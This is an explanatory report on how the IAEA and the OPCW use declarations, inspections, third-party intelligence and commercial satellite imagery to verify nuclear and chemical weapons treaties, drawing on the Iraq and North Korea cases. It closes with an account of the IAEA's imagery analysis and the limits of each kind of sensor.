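# Satellite imagery and open-source analysis inside the IAEA and the OPCW

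## How the IAEA and the OPCW gather and judge information

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague check whether states comply with the treaties against nuclear and chemical weapons. Their routine work relies on what states declare and what inspectors count, measure and sample. Since 1991 the IAEA has also used other sources, including commercial satellite images, scientific papers, trade data and intelligence that governments choose to share. The OPCW has used similar material in its investigations in Syria. Critics have accused both organisations of relying on biased or stolen evidence. To follow those disputes, readers need to know who collects the information, who judges it and which questions it can answer.

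### The treaties and the governments that judge compliance

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, states that join without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and must let the IAEA check that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. These checks are called safeguards. Most states accept them through a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all of a state's nuclear material. The model text, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), defines the objective as the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of material to nuclear weapons "or for purposes unknown". Because of those words, the agency does not have to find a bomb or show where missing plutonium went.

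In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. Comprehensive agreements were in force in 182 of those states. The other eight were the five nuclear-weapon states of the NPT, which offer some facilities voluntarily, and India, Israel and Pakistan, where safeguards cover only specified items.

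The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 member states. The OPCW collects their declarations, regularly inspects the military and industrial sites they declare, carries out challenge inspections on request and investigates alleged attacks, according to the World Federation of United Nations Associations' briefing *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025). When it investigates an alleged attack, the OPCW has to work out what happened in a particular town on a particular night, which the IAEA seldom has to do.

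In each organisation, a secretariat of permanent international staff works alongside policy-making organs in which member states vote. The IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors decides on compliance. Under the IAEA's Statute, each Board member has one vote, and a simple majority settles most questions. The outgoing Board designates some members of the next Board because they are the most advanced in nuclear technology, and the General Conference of all member states elects the rest by region. IAEA staff may not take instructions from any government, though the Director General works under the Board's authority. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council has a comparable role, under a Conference of all the parties.

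The secretariat reports facts, and the member states judge them. At the IAEA, inspectors report noncompliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board finds noncompliance, it calls on the state to remedy it and must report the matter to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The Board can make the finding, the demand and the report together or one after another, according to the article *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*.

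With Iran the process took nearly fifteen months. The IAEA's Board found Iran in noncompliance over undeclared material and activities on 12 June 2025, as it recalled in a later resolution (IAEA Board, 2026). It voted to refer Iran to the Security Council only on 9 September 2026, the first such referral of Iran in 20 years, according to *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026). IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) gives the vote as 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions. Such a vote reflects both how governments judged the evidence and what they wanted done about it, and an outsider cannot easily separate the two.

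The Board has wide room for judgement. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines noncompliance as a violation of a state's obligations under its safeguards agreement, without specifying how serious the violation must be. Findings of noncompliance have still been rare, and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2022) counted only six cases up to mid-2022. The Board can also report a state to the Security Council without proof of a violation. The model agreement allows this when the Board finds that the agency "is not able to verify" that no diversion took place, so the Board can still report a state that shuts inspectors out.

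The OPCW divides the work in the same way. Its Fact-Finding Mission (FFM) establishes whether chemical weapons were used in Syria, but not who used them. Its Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) identifies the users. Even the IIT cannot make final findings of noncompliance, which it leaves to the policy-making organs, as the OPCW (2026) restated in the team's fifth report. Member states can draw further conclusions from such a report. In one decision, reported by the news site HSToday, the Executive Council inferred from an attack the investigators had established that Syria's declaration was false. It reasoned that if Syria had used chemical weapons, it could not have declared and destroyed all of them.

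### Three classes of information

The IAEA sorts what it knows about a state into three classes:

- what the state itself provides, such as accounting reports and descriptions of its facilities;
- what the agency's own safeguards work produces, including measurements, camera recordings and the analysis of samples;
- everything else, from trade journals to foreign intelligence.

The best public figures on volume come from the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), which the Director General prepared to answer questions from member states. Each year the agency received about 700,000 entries in nuclear accounting reports, about 2,100 declarations under additional protocols (further agreements that give it more information and wider access), and about 150 reports of nuclear-related purchase enquiries that suppliers had turned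 down. It gave no total for open-source material, but it subscribed to several commercial databases and had contracts with about 20 providers of satellite imagery. It described information from third parties as "a very small part" of what it had.

Member states were then arguing over third-party information, so the secretariat had a reason to stress how little of it there was. The proportions also measure the quantity of information rather than its importance. An accounting entry may record only one batch of fuel moving between two plants, while a single refused export may point to a plant that appears in none of the 700,000 entries. The IAEA itself called third-party information potentially important and added that some of it had proved credible and some had not. For a state that has declared little or no nuclear material, the agency has few reports and few inspections to work from, so it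 looks more to public sources and to other states' reports of their exports to that state.

Much of the later argument depends on how outside information reached the agency. Open-source information is whatever anyone can lawfully obtain or buy, such as a nuclear power company's annual report. Third-party information is what another state, an organisation or a person volunteers about the state in question. For example, a government might tell the IAEA that it blocked a sale of centrifuge parts to a buyer there. National technical means are a state's own instruments for monitoring others, such as reconnaissance satellites. The IAEA receives data from such a satellite only if its owner shares them, and then treats them as third-party information.

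Two satellite images of the same building can carry different weight as evidence, depending on who supplied them. If the IAEA bought the image from a company, the accused state can buy it too and dispute the agency's interpretation. If an intelligence service supplied it, the agency has to decide how far to trust a source that has its own interests, and it may not be free to show the original. Under the IAEA Statute, each member should provide information that would, "in the judgement of the member, be helpful to the Agency". Members therefore choose what to share, and their selection may be one-sided even if every item is genuine.

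IAEA staff with the relevant expertise first check the accuracy and credibility of each item of information, whatever its source. For an article on uranium conversion, they ask whether the journal is reputable, whether the results contain technical flaws and whether the experiments used nuclear material. The agency forms a state evaluation group for each state under safeguards, and this group then compares the item with everything else known about the state. If something does not fit, the agency first raises it with the state, which it said in 2014 resolves the concern in most cases. The group's findings go through internal review to the Director General, who reports on all states to the Board once a year.

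The OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) uses laboratory results, witness statements, satellite imagery and open sources. It has no power to compel anyone to hand over material, so it depends on what states and others volunteer.

### Correct declarations and complete ones

A state's declaration is correct if the declared material is present in the stated amounts, and complete if it leaves out nothing the state was required to declare.

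Checking correctness is a form of auditing. For each accounting area the inspectors draw up a balance, which in its simplest form is:

material unaccounted for = (opening inventory + receipts and other increases − shipments and other decreases) − closing inventory

If a plant starts the year with 1,000 kilograms of uranium, receives 200 and ships 150, its books should show 1,050. If a physical count finds 1,046, four kilograms are unaccounted for, and the inspectors must judge whether measurement error explains the gap. For this they need the state's records, their own instruments and access to the plant. The audit does not depend on outside information, but such information can help. For example, the IAEA compares reported stocks of depleted uranium with its directory of radiotherapy centres, whose machines may use the metal as shielding.

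Even if the nuclear material at a declared plant matches the state's records exactly, the state could be enriching uranium at another plant that it never declared. To look for such a plant, the IAEA needs a lead from outside the declaration, such as another state's record of an export with no matching import, or an image of unexplained construction. Its own inspectors sometimes find a lead when a swipe sample from a declared site contains particles that the declared process could not have produced. Inspectors will miss a hidden site with no such link to a declared one unless information comes from elsewhere.

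The difference also shows in the agency's targets. At declared facilities it plans inspections to detect a diversion with a probability of 90, 50 or 20 per cent, depending on the material and the purpose of the visit. It aims to do so within a month for unirradiated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for spent fuel and a year for low-enriched or natural uranium. For undeclared activities, the IAEA said in 2014 that it would specify the level of effort only "in more general terms". That is understandable, since inspectors have no list of undeclared items to sample from, as they do for declared ones.

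A comprehensive safeguards agreement legally applies to all of a state's nuclear material, declared or not. On routine visits, however, inspectors may enter only agreed points in declared facilities. The IAEA's Board approved the model text of the additional protocol in 1997 to try to close this gap. By 30 June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had an additional protocol in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

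The wording of the IAEA's yearly conclusions reflects how much it could establish about each state. For 2024, it concluded that "all nuclear material" remained in peaceful activities in 75 states with both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol. It could conclude this only about declared material in another 61 such states, where its evaluation was still going on, and in 31 states that had no protocol.

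Outside information cannot replace the IAEA's audit of declared nuclear material. Satellite images may show damage to a building, but they cannot show how much uranium is inside. In January 2026 the IAEA (2026) warned Iran that without declarations, reports and access it would be unable to conclude that no declared material had been diverted.

### Four kinds of inspection

How far inspectors can pursue a lead depends on the legal basis of the visit. In a routine inspection, IAEA staff go to a declared facility, compare reports with records and verify the quantity and composition of the material. They give at least 24 hours' notice if the inspection involves plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and at least a week otherwise, though they may make some visits unannounced. An additional protocol gives them complementary access, which lets them look for undeclared material on nuclear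 sites and visit other locations to resolve a question or inconsistency. The notice is normally 24 hours, but two hours or less if they are already on site for another visit. They may not use complementary access mechanically or systematically, and they use it much less often than ordinary inspection. Between July 2021 and June 2022, the agency carried out 2,262 inspections and 140 complementary accesses, according to Hiroshima for Peace.

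The comprehensive agreement itself allows the agency to seek a special inspection when it considers the information from the state, including the state's explanations, inadequate for its task. A special inspection can extend to places that routine inspectors may not enter, but the agency must first consult the state and get its agreement to the extra access. If the state refuses, the Board may decide that access is "essential and urgent" and call on the state to give it without delay.

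Only a member state can request a challenge inspection at the OPCW. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, lets it request one at any place under another member's jurisdiction or control, but it must supply the information behind its suspicion. The accuser is therefore known from the start, whereas at the IAEA a government can pass on a tip and leave the secretariat to decide whether to act. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice of the team's arrival. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members (31 of 41) vote to do so within 12 hours of receiving the request. The inspected state may shield sensitive installations and information unrelated to the convention. Afterwards the team reports its factual findings and how much access it received, and the Council considers whether any noncompliance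 occurred. The Council also considers whether the requesting state abused its right to request an inspection and, if so, whether that state should bear some of the cost.

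## Iraq and North Korea, where the IAEA began to use outside intelligence

Until 1991 the IAEA put nearly all its effort into checking whether states' declarations were correct, rather than whether they were complete. Within two years, Iraq and North Korea had shown the weakness of that approach. Iraq had run part of a secret weapons programme on a site that inspectors visited twice a year. North Korea declared a quantity of plutonium that did not match the agency's samples. In both countries, foreign intelligence helped inspectors decide where to look.

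### What routine inspections missed in Iraq

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and its declared nuclear work took place at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad with hundreds of buildings. Inspectors could enter four locations there: two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a fuel store. That account comes from former IAEA staff interviewed for *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history from the US national laboratory PNNL. Inspectors came every April and November. Jacques Baute, who later led the agency's work in Iraq, notes that Iraq could use even the inspected buildings for something else between visits.

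Elsewhere at Tuwaitha, Iraqi scientists separated plutonium, converted uranium and tested enrichment equipment. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) also describes larger plants across the country. The most important was Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, built to enrich uranium with machines called calutrons. A calutron sends charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 more sharply than that of uranium-238, so operators can collect the two separately. The United States had used calutrons for its first atomic bombs. American analysts thought they were too slow and inefficient for Iraq to use, according to the press report *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*.

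Iraq violated its agreement by concealing nuclear material, but the rules also let it withhold a good deal of information. It did not have to report factories that made calutron or centrifuge parts, because they handled no nuclear material. It also did not have to report where it produced more than 100 tons of uranium concentrate, because the material was not yet pure enough for full safeguards to apply. And it could build an entire enrichment plant without telling the IAEA until 180 days before the first uranium arrived.

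According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, Iraq later admitted that it had planned to divert even its declared, safeguarded highly enriched uranium after the routine inspection of November 1990. It meant to have the uranium ready for a weapon by April 1991, about when the next inspection was due.

Baute thinks that a look at open sources in the late 1980s would have revealed Iraq's interest in centrifuges, because it was shopping for parts abroad. The calutrons were almost entirely home-made and left far fewer traces. Some governments were tracking and blocking Iraq's centrifuge purchases in the year before the 1991 Gulf War, but they did not give the IAEA evidence of the secret programme. At least one of them also suspected Tarmiya. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that a tip about Tarmiya would have justified a special inspection in 1990, since the agency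 would have needed much stronger evidence.

### How inspectors found the enrichment programme

After the war, the ceasefire terms in UN Security Council Resolution 687 gave the IAEA powers that no safeguards agreement provides. Inspectors could go anywhere in Iraq without notice, demand documents and question anyone. The agency worked alongside UNSCOM, a new UN commission for Iraq's other weapons. UNSCOM later faced accusations that governments had used it to spy.

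*IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) describes the inspections mission by mission from inside the agency's team. The inspectors on the first mission arrived in May 1991 with briefings from national intelligence sources. They were allowed to use one overhead picture of Tuwaitha, which showed a large development area, hidden behind earth banks more than 30 metres high, that earlier inspectors had never entered. They found bombed buildings stripped of equipment, along with burned records and debris scattered to cover traces. At Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, they noticed an enormous electricity supply and rows of identical distribution cabinets.

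The inspectors' briefing had told them to look for centrifuges at Tarmiya, but the site was built for electromagnetic enrichment. They learned this over the following weeks from two sources. An Iraqi engineer who had defected described a large set of electromagnetic machines that had escaped the bombing. In Vienna, a veteran of the American wartime programme studied the inspectors' own photographs of Tarmiya and said that one hall was for enriching uranium to about 5 per cent and the other for enriching it further. Iraq later confirmed that layout.

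Reconnaissance photographs then showed Iraqis digging up large discs, later identified as magnets, outside Tuwaitha just after the first team had left. In June a second team followed the discs to a military camp, but guards kept it out for three days, and by then the equipment was gone. Acting on new intelligence about the equipment's location, the team arrived unannounced at another camp. While guards argued at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with calutron parts. On 7 July, with the Security Council threatening further pressure, Iraq declared calutron, centrifuge and chemical enrichment work.

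In September a source inside Iraq revealed where officials were temporarily keeping weapons documents. The IAEA learned of this in time for its sixth team to find them there. When the inspectors refused to give up the papers, Iraqi forces held them in a Baghdad car park for several days. One of the papers was a progress report on an implosion bomb, which proved that Iraq had a weapons programme as well as an enrichment programme.

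This was the IAEA's first substantial use of intelligence from member states, and the intelligence varied in quality. Inspectors confirmed what the defector reportedly said about Tuwaitha and Tarmiya. A leaked intelligence estimate that Iraq had already made about 12 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium proved unfounded. An official quoted in *The high-stakes shell game Iraq has played with its clandestine nuclear…* called it a "severe worst-case scenario" built on assumptions without evidence. Other tips sent teams to places that had nothing to do with nuclear work. Baute says this did little harm in Iraq, where inspectors could go anywhere and finding nothing at a site was still useful. Under an ordinary safeguards agreement, a special inspection that found nothing would do the agency far more harm.

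Baute also regards intelligence as a small but vital part of the total. Iraq's declaration grew from one page to several thousand because inspectors kept confronting officials with contradictions. The inspectors took swipe samples by wiping surfaces with cloth, then analysed single particles to show that nuclear material had been present where Iraq denied it. The agency used the technique in North Korea the following year.

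### North Korea's plutonium and the American images

North Korea's safeguards agreement came into force in April 1992, and in May the country sent the IAEA its initial report on its nuclear material. It declared a small reactor at Yongbyon and a nearly finished "Radiochemical Laboratory", which was in fact a large plant for separating plutonium from spent fuel. It said it had run the plant once, in 1990, on a few dozen damaged fuel elements, and had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium.

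Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the liquid waste, and took wipe samples from the sealed boxes in which workers had handled the plutonium. North Korea allowed this voluntarily, apparently without knowing how much the analysis could reveal. The composition of plutonium depends on how long the fuel has been in a reactor, so plutonium and waste from the same batch of fuel should match. Analysts can also tell when plutonium was separated, because separation removes americium, which then builds up steadily as one plutonium isotope decays.

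From July 1992 the results conflicted with the declaration. Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, set out the main points to the UN Security Council in a briefing published by the IAEA (1993):

- the waste had a composition that implied some undeclared plutonium;
- the declared plutonium implied some waste that inspectors had not seen;
- there appeared to have been several rounds of separation, where North Korea declared one.

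Blix compared the plutonium and the waste to "two gloves which don't match". The agency reached these findings through its own measurements, without needing foreign intelligence. The findings could not show how much plutonium was missing, and Blix said it might be grams or kilograms.

The missing waste offered a way to find out how much plutonium North Korea had separated. A few kilograms of plutonium would fit in a fist, but by Blix's figures each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. The declared amount would leave less than 20 cubic metres, while five kilograms would leave about 1,000, which is much harder to hide.

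The agency already had information from another government about possible waste sites at Yongbyon. In September 1992 North Korea let officials briefly visit two places. They concluded that one had no nuclear purpose. The other, near the Radiochemical Laboratory, looked like a one-storey building containing military equipment. American satellite images taken during its construction showed a lower storey, since hidden by landscaping, with a layout that suggested waste storage. Images from that autumn showed a second site, which closely resembled a waste site the IAEA knew at Tuwaitha, being covered with earth and planted with trees. Analysts now call these two suspected waste sites Building 500 and the Old Waste Site, as does 38 North's *Satellite Imagery Reveals New Activity at the Old Waste Site at Yongbyon* (2023).

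The images therefore added two locations and signs of concealment. They could not show whether the sites held waste or how much plutonium North Korea had made. The United States suspected that the reactor's entire fuel load had gone through the plant, but only samples from the sites could have tested this suspicion.

### The special inspection request and North Korea's refusal

Blix first tried to gain access to the sites without a formal demand. At a meeting in Vienna that ended on 1 December 1992, he asked for another visit under North Korea's earlier invitation to see sites, declared or not. After further talks and another inspection, the agency still had no access. On 9 February 1993 he requested a special inspection of both sites, the first the agency had sought at an undeclared location against a state's wishes.

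The Board of Governors took up the case in a closed session later that month. The secretariat presented the sample results and then the satellite images, including the sequence showing the waste site being covered with soil and trees. Rosenthal and colleagues describe the governors as "stunned to silence". On 25 February the Board decided without a vote that access was "essential and urgent" and told Blix to report back within a month.

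North Korea refused, citing a joint military exercise by the United States and South Korea, and on 12 March announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board found that North Korea was in noncompliance and that the agency could not verify that no material had been diverted. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), North Korea had broken its agreement by denying access to information and to the two sites, and by shutting out ordinary inspectors. These breaches were the legal grounds for finding noncompliance, so the Board did not have to decide whether the buildings contained waste.

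North Korea had objected in January that the sites were military and that the IAEA was using information from a third party. By March it was claiming that the United States, with which it was still formally at war, had fabricated the intelligence. It argued that an inspection would legitimise American espionage and lead to demands to inspect one military site after another. It also accused the agency of bias for ignoring American nuclear weapons that it said were in South Korea.

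The agency replied that its doubts had begun with its own samples and North Korea's statements, and that given those doubts it could not ignore what it knew about the two sites. The dates support this, since the discrepancies appeared in July 1992 and the first site visits took place in September. Blix added that calling a site military could not exempt it from inspection, but he offered to discuss ways to protect military secrets as long as inspectors could still take samples.

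That reply explains why the agency was suspicious but does not prove the images were genuine. *Commercial Satellite Imagery as an Evolving Open-Source Verification Technology* (Pabian, 2015) records that the secretariat could not buy comparable pictures in 1993 and did not set up its own satellite imagery unit until 2001. It could check the images only against what its officials had seen on their visit and its knowledge of Tuwaitha. Samples would have settled the matter whatever the motives of the government that supplied the pictures. For North Korea, however, letting inspectors into a military site was itself harmful, and no sampling arrangement would have removed that harm entirely. North Korea never gave inspectors access to either site.

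### What the Board accepted between 1991 and 1997

The Board had begun to widen the agency's task before it saw the North Korean images. *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, by Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, traces the decisions. In September 1991 the Board and the General Conference asked Blix to verify that South Africa's declaration was complete as well as correct. In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed the agency's right to conduct special inspections and to have access to additional information and locations, though it expected such inspections "only on rare occasions", according to the IAEA's *Strengthening of the Safeguards System* (1992). It also asked states to submit plans for new facilities at least 180 days before construction began, which closed one of the gaps Iraq had used.

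Foreign intelligence was more sensitive. The Board had long held that the secretariat should not use information that only some states could provide. It made an exception for Iraq, reasoning that the work there was disarmament ordered by the Security Council, not safeguards. Richard Hooper, an IAEA official who worked on the Iraq inspections, told PNNL's interviewers that the North Korean case ended this distinction. From then on, he said, everyone understood that the secretariat would accept third-party information as a routine part of safeguards.

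The Board did not write that understanding into its February 1993 resolution. The resolution refers to the results of inspections and sample analysis, but not to satellite images or intelligence. Rockwood reads the decisions of these years together as confirming the agency's right to use all relevant information available to it. The precedent is strong, because governors saw the images and then demanded access to the places shown in them, but states could still argue later about exactly what they had accepted.

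The secretariat also set up its first open-source analysis unit in 1991. It had not reviewed public sources systematically before. In 1995 it produced its first state evaluation report, which covered a whole country instead of a single facility.

Larger changes came through Programme 93+2, which Hooper managed. It was named for the plan to finish within two years of 1993, in time for a major NPT conference. About a dozen states helped test environmental sampling around nuclear plants. Hooper invited Board members to read the full results in his office, and only the Iranian and Israeli representatives came. In 1995 Blix told the Board that he would introduce the measures that existing agreements allowed, including environmental sampling wherever inspectors had access. The Board took note, which in practice let him proceed.

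Some governments thought the agency needed no further powers, because it could already demand special inspections. Hooper answered that the harder problem was getting information, much of which existing agreements did not require states to provide. The remaining measures therefore went into a new legal text, the Model Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in May 1997.

Several of the protocol's provisions respond directly to the Iraqi case. A state that accepts the protocol must report certain nuclear research and manufacturing even if no uranium or plutonium is involved, and complementary access would have let inspectors into the other buildings at Tuwaitha. Governments also narrowed the text to limit the burden on their industries. The IAEA had proposed reporting and verifying both imports and exports of nuclear equipment, but the protocol requires routine reports only of exports.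 Its equipment lists omit dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses, although much of the equipment behind Iraq's programme was dual-use.

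## The IAEA's own imagery and open-source analysts

Ten years after the IAEA showed American satellite images of Yongbyon to its Board, it was buying images itself and employing specialists to interpret them. The agency still has no satellites. It can decide which sites to look at and draw its own conclusions, but it gets the images from companies, and governments can restrict what those companies release.

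### From feasibility studies to a working unit

In 1993 and 1994 an expert group that advises the IAEA's Director General, then Hans Blix, drew up proposals for detecting undeclared nuclear activities. One was to assess whether commercial satellite images would be useful, affordable and acceptable to member states. Blix took up the idea at the 1995 NPT conference. He saw no good reason for the agency to avoid information that anyone could buy, though he preferred to get it from several suppliers or from an international satellite agency. This history comes from Jasani, Richter and colleagues' *Possible Applications of Commercial Satellite Imagery for International Safeguards*, a British-German feasibility study that began in 1994.

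The researchers tested commercial images in a dozen case studies. These covered Tuwaitha, North Korea's nuclear facilities and well-known European plants such as Sellafield in Britain and Almelo in the Netherlands, where an analyst can check an interpretation against what is already known. French images then on sale had pixels 10 metres across, and Russian ones about 2 metres. Jasani and colleagues argued that the IAEA could have used such images to support its request for special inspections in North Korea. That seems optimistic, because a modest building covers only a few pixels in a 10-metre image. An analyst could hardly have used one to make out the layout of a hidden lower storey, which the American images showed.

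Ikonos, an American satellite launched on 24 September 1999, was the first commercial satellite to deliver images with pixels smaller than a metre. *Space-Borne Remote Sensing Data Capabilities to Support Safeguards Needs*, by five IAEA specialists (Lafitte, Johnson and colleagues, 2021), describes this as the point when commercial imagery became suitable for safeguards.

Four months after the launch, the Swedish nuclear inspectorate published Andersson's *IAEA Safeguards* (2000), a plan for an IAEA imagery unit. The main version had four experts handling three dossiers a week on a budget of about $1.5 million a year, or roughly $10,000 a dossier. A team of three would have cost $0.9 million and a team of five $1.7 million. Andersson expected the unit to be fully operational after three years.

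The IAEA set up its Satellite Imagery Analysis Unit in 2001, and the unit began work the next year, according to the IAEA's *Development and Implementation Support Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023* (2022). By 2016, a State Infrastructure Analysis Section in the safeguards department handled the imagery work, as Quevenco (2016) reported in *Completing the picture*.

### Analysts and images

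Andersson's proposed figures are still the most specific ones publicly available. In its 2022 plan for imagery analysis, the IAEA asks for more data scientists, more training and at least 300 terabytes of storage, but it does not state how many analysts it has or what they cost.

The agency is more open about the skills its analysts need. They have to understand remote sensing, mapping software, some chemistry and the industrial processes of the nuclear fuel cycle. They visit mines, enrichment plants, reactors and waste stores to learn what such sites look like, because someone who has never seen a heavy water plant is unlikely to recognise one in a satellite image.

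Yearly totals of images are also public. From the agency's annual figures, Parada, Martindale and colleagues (2024), in *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, compiled this series:

| Year | Satellite images acquired by the IAEA |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 556 |
| 2018 | 936 |
| 2019 | 1,951 |
| 2020 | 1,264 |
| 2021 | 1,786 |
| 2022 | 1,795 |
| 2023 | 1,768 |

The 2023 total is about five images a day for the whole world. It had barely changed since 2021, although companies were launching satellites rapidly. One reason may be that the agency also subscribes to services that stream images online, and the totals may not include everything analysts view that way. Analysts may also have lacked the time to study more images. Lafitte and colleagues wrote in 2021 that requests for analysis were growing faster than the number of people available to do it.

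### How an image becomes a question to a state

The agency routinely uses imagery to check what states declare, plan inspections, follow changes at known sites and look for undeclared ones. In a hypothetical example, an enrichment plant stores uranium hexafluoride, the compound it enriches, in steel cylinders in an open yard. A standard large cylinder is about 1.2 metres wide and 3.8 metres long.

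The imagery analyst and colleagues who know the plant first agree on what they need to see and which sensor could show it. The analyst then searches suppliers' archives or orders a new image, known as tasking. Most satellites take pictures only where a customer has asked for them, so the archives may have no image from the month that matters.

Next, the analyst corrects the image for camera angle, terrain and light, and aligns it with older images of the site. Otherwise, a building photographed from two directions can appear to have moved.

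Analysts then compare the image with a baseline. For a site the agency knows, the baseline is a plan of its buildings, which analysts draw from earlier images and check against the state's declaration. A state with an additional protocol must describe every building on a nuclear site, so analysts can go through them one at a time. In change detection, software compares each pixel or object in the older image with its counterpart in the newer one and measures the difference.

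The analyst then has to say what the changed objects are. Cooling towers, chimneys, electrical switchyards and water outlets help to identify a plant, and plumes, vehicles and deliveries show whether it is working. How much the analyst can make out depends on the size of the object in pixels. For one cylinder in the imaginary yard:

- at 30 centimetres per pixel, it covers about 4 by 13 pixels, and the analyst can count cylinders individually;
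- at 50 centimetres, it covers about 2 by 8 pixels, and neighbouring cylinders start to merge;
- at 3 metres, it covers little more than one pixel, and the analyst can see only how much of the yard is full.

A single cylinder is therefore about the smallest object of interest that even the 30-centimetre image shows reliably. Its valve and serial number are too small to see. The analyst cannot tell at any resolution whether a cylinder is full or how enriched its contents are.

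Suppose the analyst counts 460 cylinders where the state's reports imply 400. The extra 60 may be empty, or may have been delivered after the last report. To find out, the analyst compares the image with the state's accounting reports, other states' export records and trade data. Lafitte and colleagues describe the analysis as starting with what the image shows and adding other safeguards information afterwards. That order is sensible because an analyst who already believes a building is a centrifuge hall will tend to find signs of one.

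A second analyst should check the count and the interpretation before anyone relies on them. Lafitte and colleagues do not describe such a review, and the IAEA's 2022 plan includes only a general aim of improving quality control for mapping data. For states with complex nuclear industries, imagery analysts are members of the state evaluation group, so they can tell the group how sure they are. If the group cannot resolve the discrepancy, it can ask inspectors to count and weigh cylinders on their next visit, or the agency can write to the state. In February 2026, for example, the IAEA told Iran that commercial images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan.

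The agency relies more on imagery where inspectors cannot go. Quevenco describes how it uses satellite images to follow construction and activity at Yongbyon, and keeps an up-to-date inspection plan in case North Korea lets inspectors return. After the earthquake of March 2011, the agency used imagery to look for damage at nuclear sites across Japan. By the end of May it had acquired 157 images, 130 of them donated. The first images showed damage at several sites, and attention soon turned to Fukushima Daiichi.

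### What each sensor misses

Ordinary optical images are the easiest to interpret, and the best commercial ones have pixels of about 30 centimetres. Lafitte and colleagues put the practical limit for satellites at about 15 centimetres, because water in the atmosphere blurs anything finer. Some suppliers sell "15-centimetre" images, which are 30-centimetre images sharpened by software. These look clearer, but the software has estimated the extra detail from patterns in other images, so a state accused based on that detail would have good grounds to object.

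| Imagery | Typical pixel size | What it adds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high resolution optical | 0.3–1 m | Buildings, vehicles, individual cylinders | Anything at night, under cloud or indoors |
| High-revisit optical | 1–5 m | Changes from day to day | Small objects, and cloudy days |
| Radar | 0.25–50 m | Night and cloud cover, ground movement | What a changed object is |
| Thermal infrared | Historically 100 m or more | Heat from a working plant | Small plants and those that release little heat |
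| Short-wave infrared | 3.7 m at best in 2021 | Minerals, moisture, waste ponds | Fine detail |
| Hyperspectral | Often about 30 m | Identification of materials | Small sites |

High-revisit images come from large fleets of small satellites. By 2021 the American company Planet had more than 180 and advertised up to 12 images of a place per day, with an average of seven. In practice the supply is less even, and an example in Lafitte and colleagues' paper has images from eight days out of eleven, with between one and eight images on each. The agency used such images to watch selected sites when the pandemic restricted travel, and checked what it saw against sharper images. Supply can also stop for political reasons. In April 2026 Planet said it would withhold images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone indefinitely at the US government's request, as CGTN reported in *US satellite imagery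 firm restricts distribution of Middle East conflict images* (2026).

Radar satellites send out microwaves and record the echo, so they work in the dark and through cloud. The sharpest mode covers only about 3 by 3 kilometres, while the widest covers 400 by 400 kilometres with pixels of 20 to 50 metres. Analysts compare two radar images of a site in several ways. A change in the strength of the echo may mean something large has arrived or left. A subtler method compares the phase of the echo, which is the point the returning wave has reached in its cycle. If the pattern of phases over a patch of ground no longer matches, something has disturbed the surface between the two passes. The IAEA finds combining the two methods particularly useful for large yards of casks. The analyst usually still needs an optical image to learn what changed.

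Phase also reveals slow movement of the ground. If the surface shifts by a distance *d* towards or away from the satellite, the phase changes by

Δφ = 4π*d* / λ

where λ is the wavelength. With a wavelength of 3.1 centimetres, a shift of one centimetre changes the phase by nearly two-thirds of a full cycle, which is easy to measure. In good conditions analysts can detect a few millimetres. The IAEA uses the technique to look for ground sinking above underground facilities.

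Thermal images could in principle show whether a factory is running, since nearly all industrial processes give off heat. Lafitte and colleagues call heat the most relevant sign of industrial activity, but in 2021 the pixels were so large that the method worked only for big facilities. A reactor's cooling water may stand out, but a small centrifuge plant gives off far less heat. Sensors that record many narrow bands of light can distinguish materials by colour, including colours people can't see. Each band collects little light, however, so the pixels must be larger. Near-infrared images can show vegetation stressed by a gas release, or damp on the roof of a disused workshop. In January 2026, the IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* still listed radar, thermal and multi-band analysis among the 17 capabilities for which the agency most needed outside support.

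None of these sensors can image the inside of a tunnel. While workers are digging, analysts may notice heaps of rock, new roads, power lines and perhaps sinking ground, though a deep tunnel in hard rock may barely disturb the surface. These traces show that a tunnel exists and roughly how much rock came out of it, but seldom its purpose. Once the digging stops, analysts can watch only the entrances, where a truck could be carrying uranium or concrete. To learn what is inside, the agency needs inspectors, or information from people and documents.

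### Papers, procurement and trade

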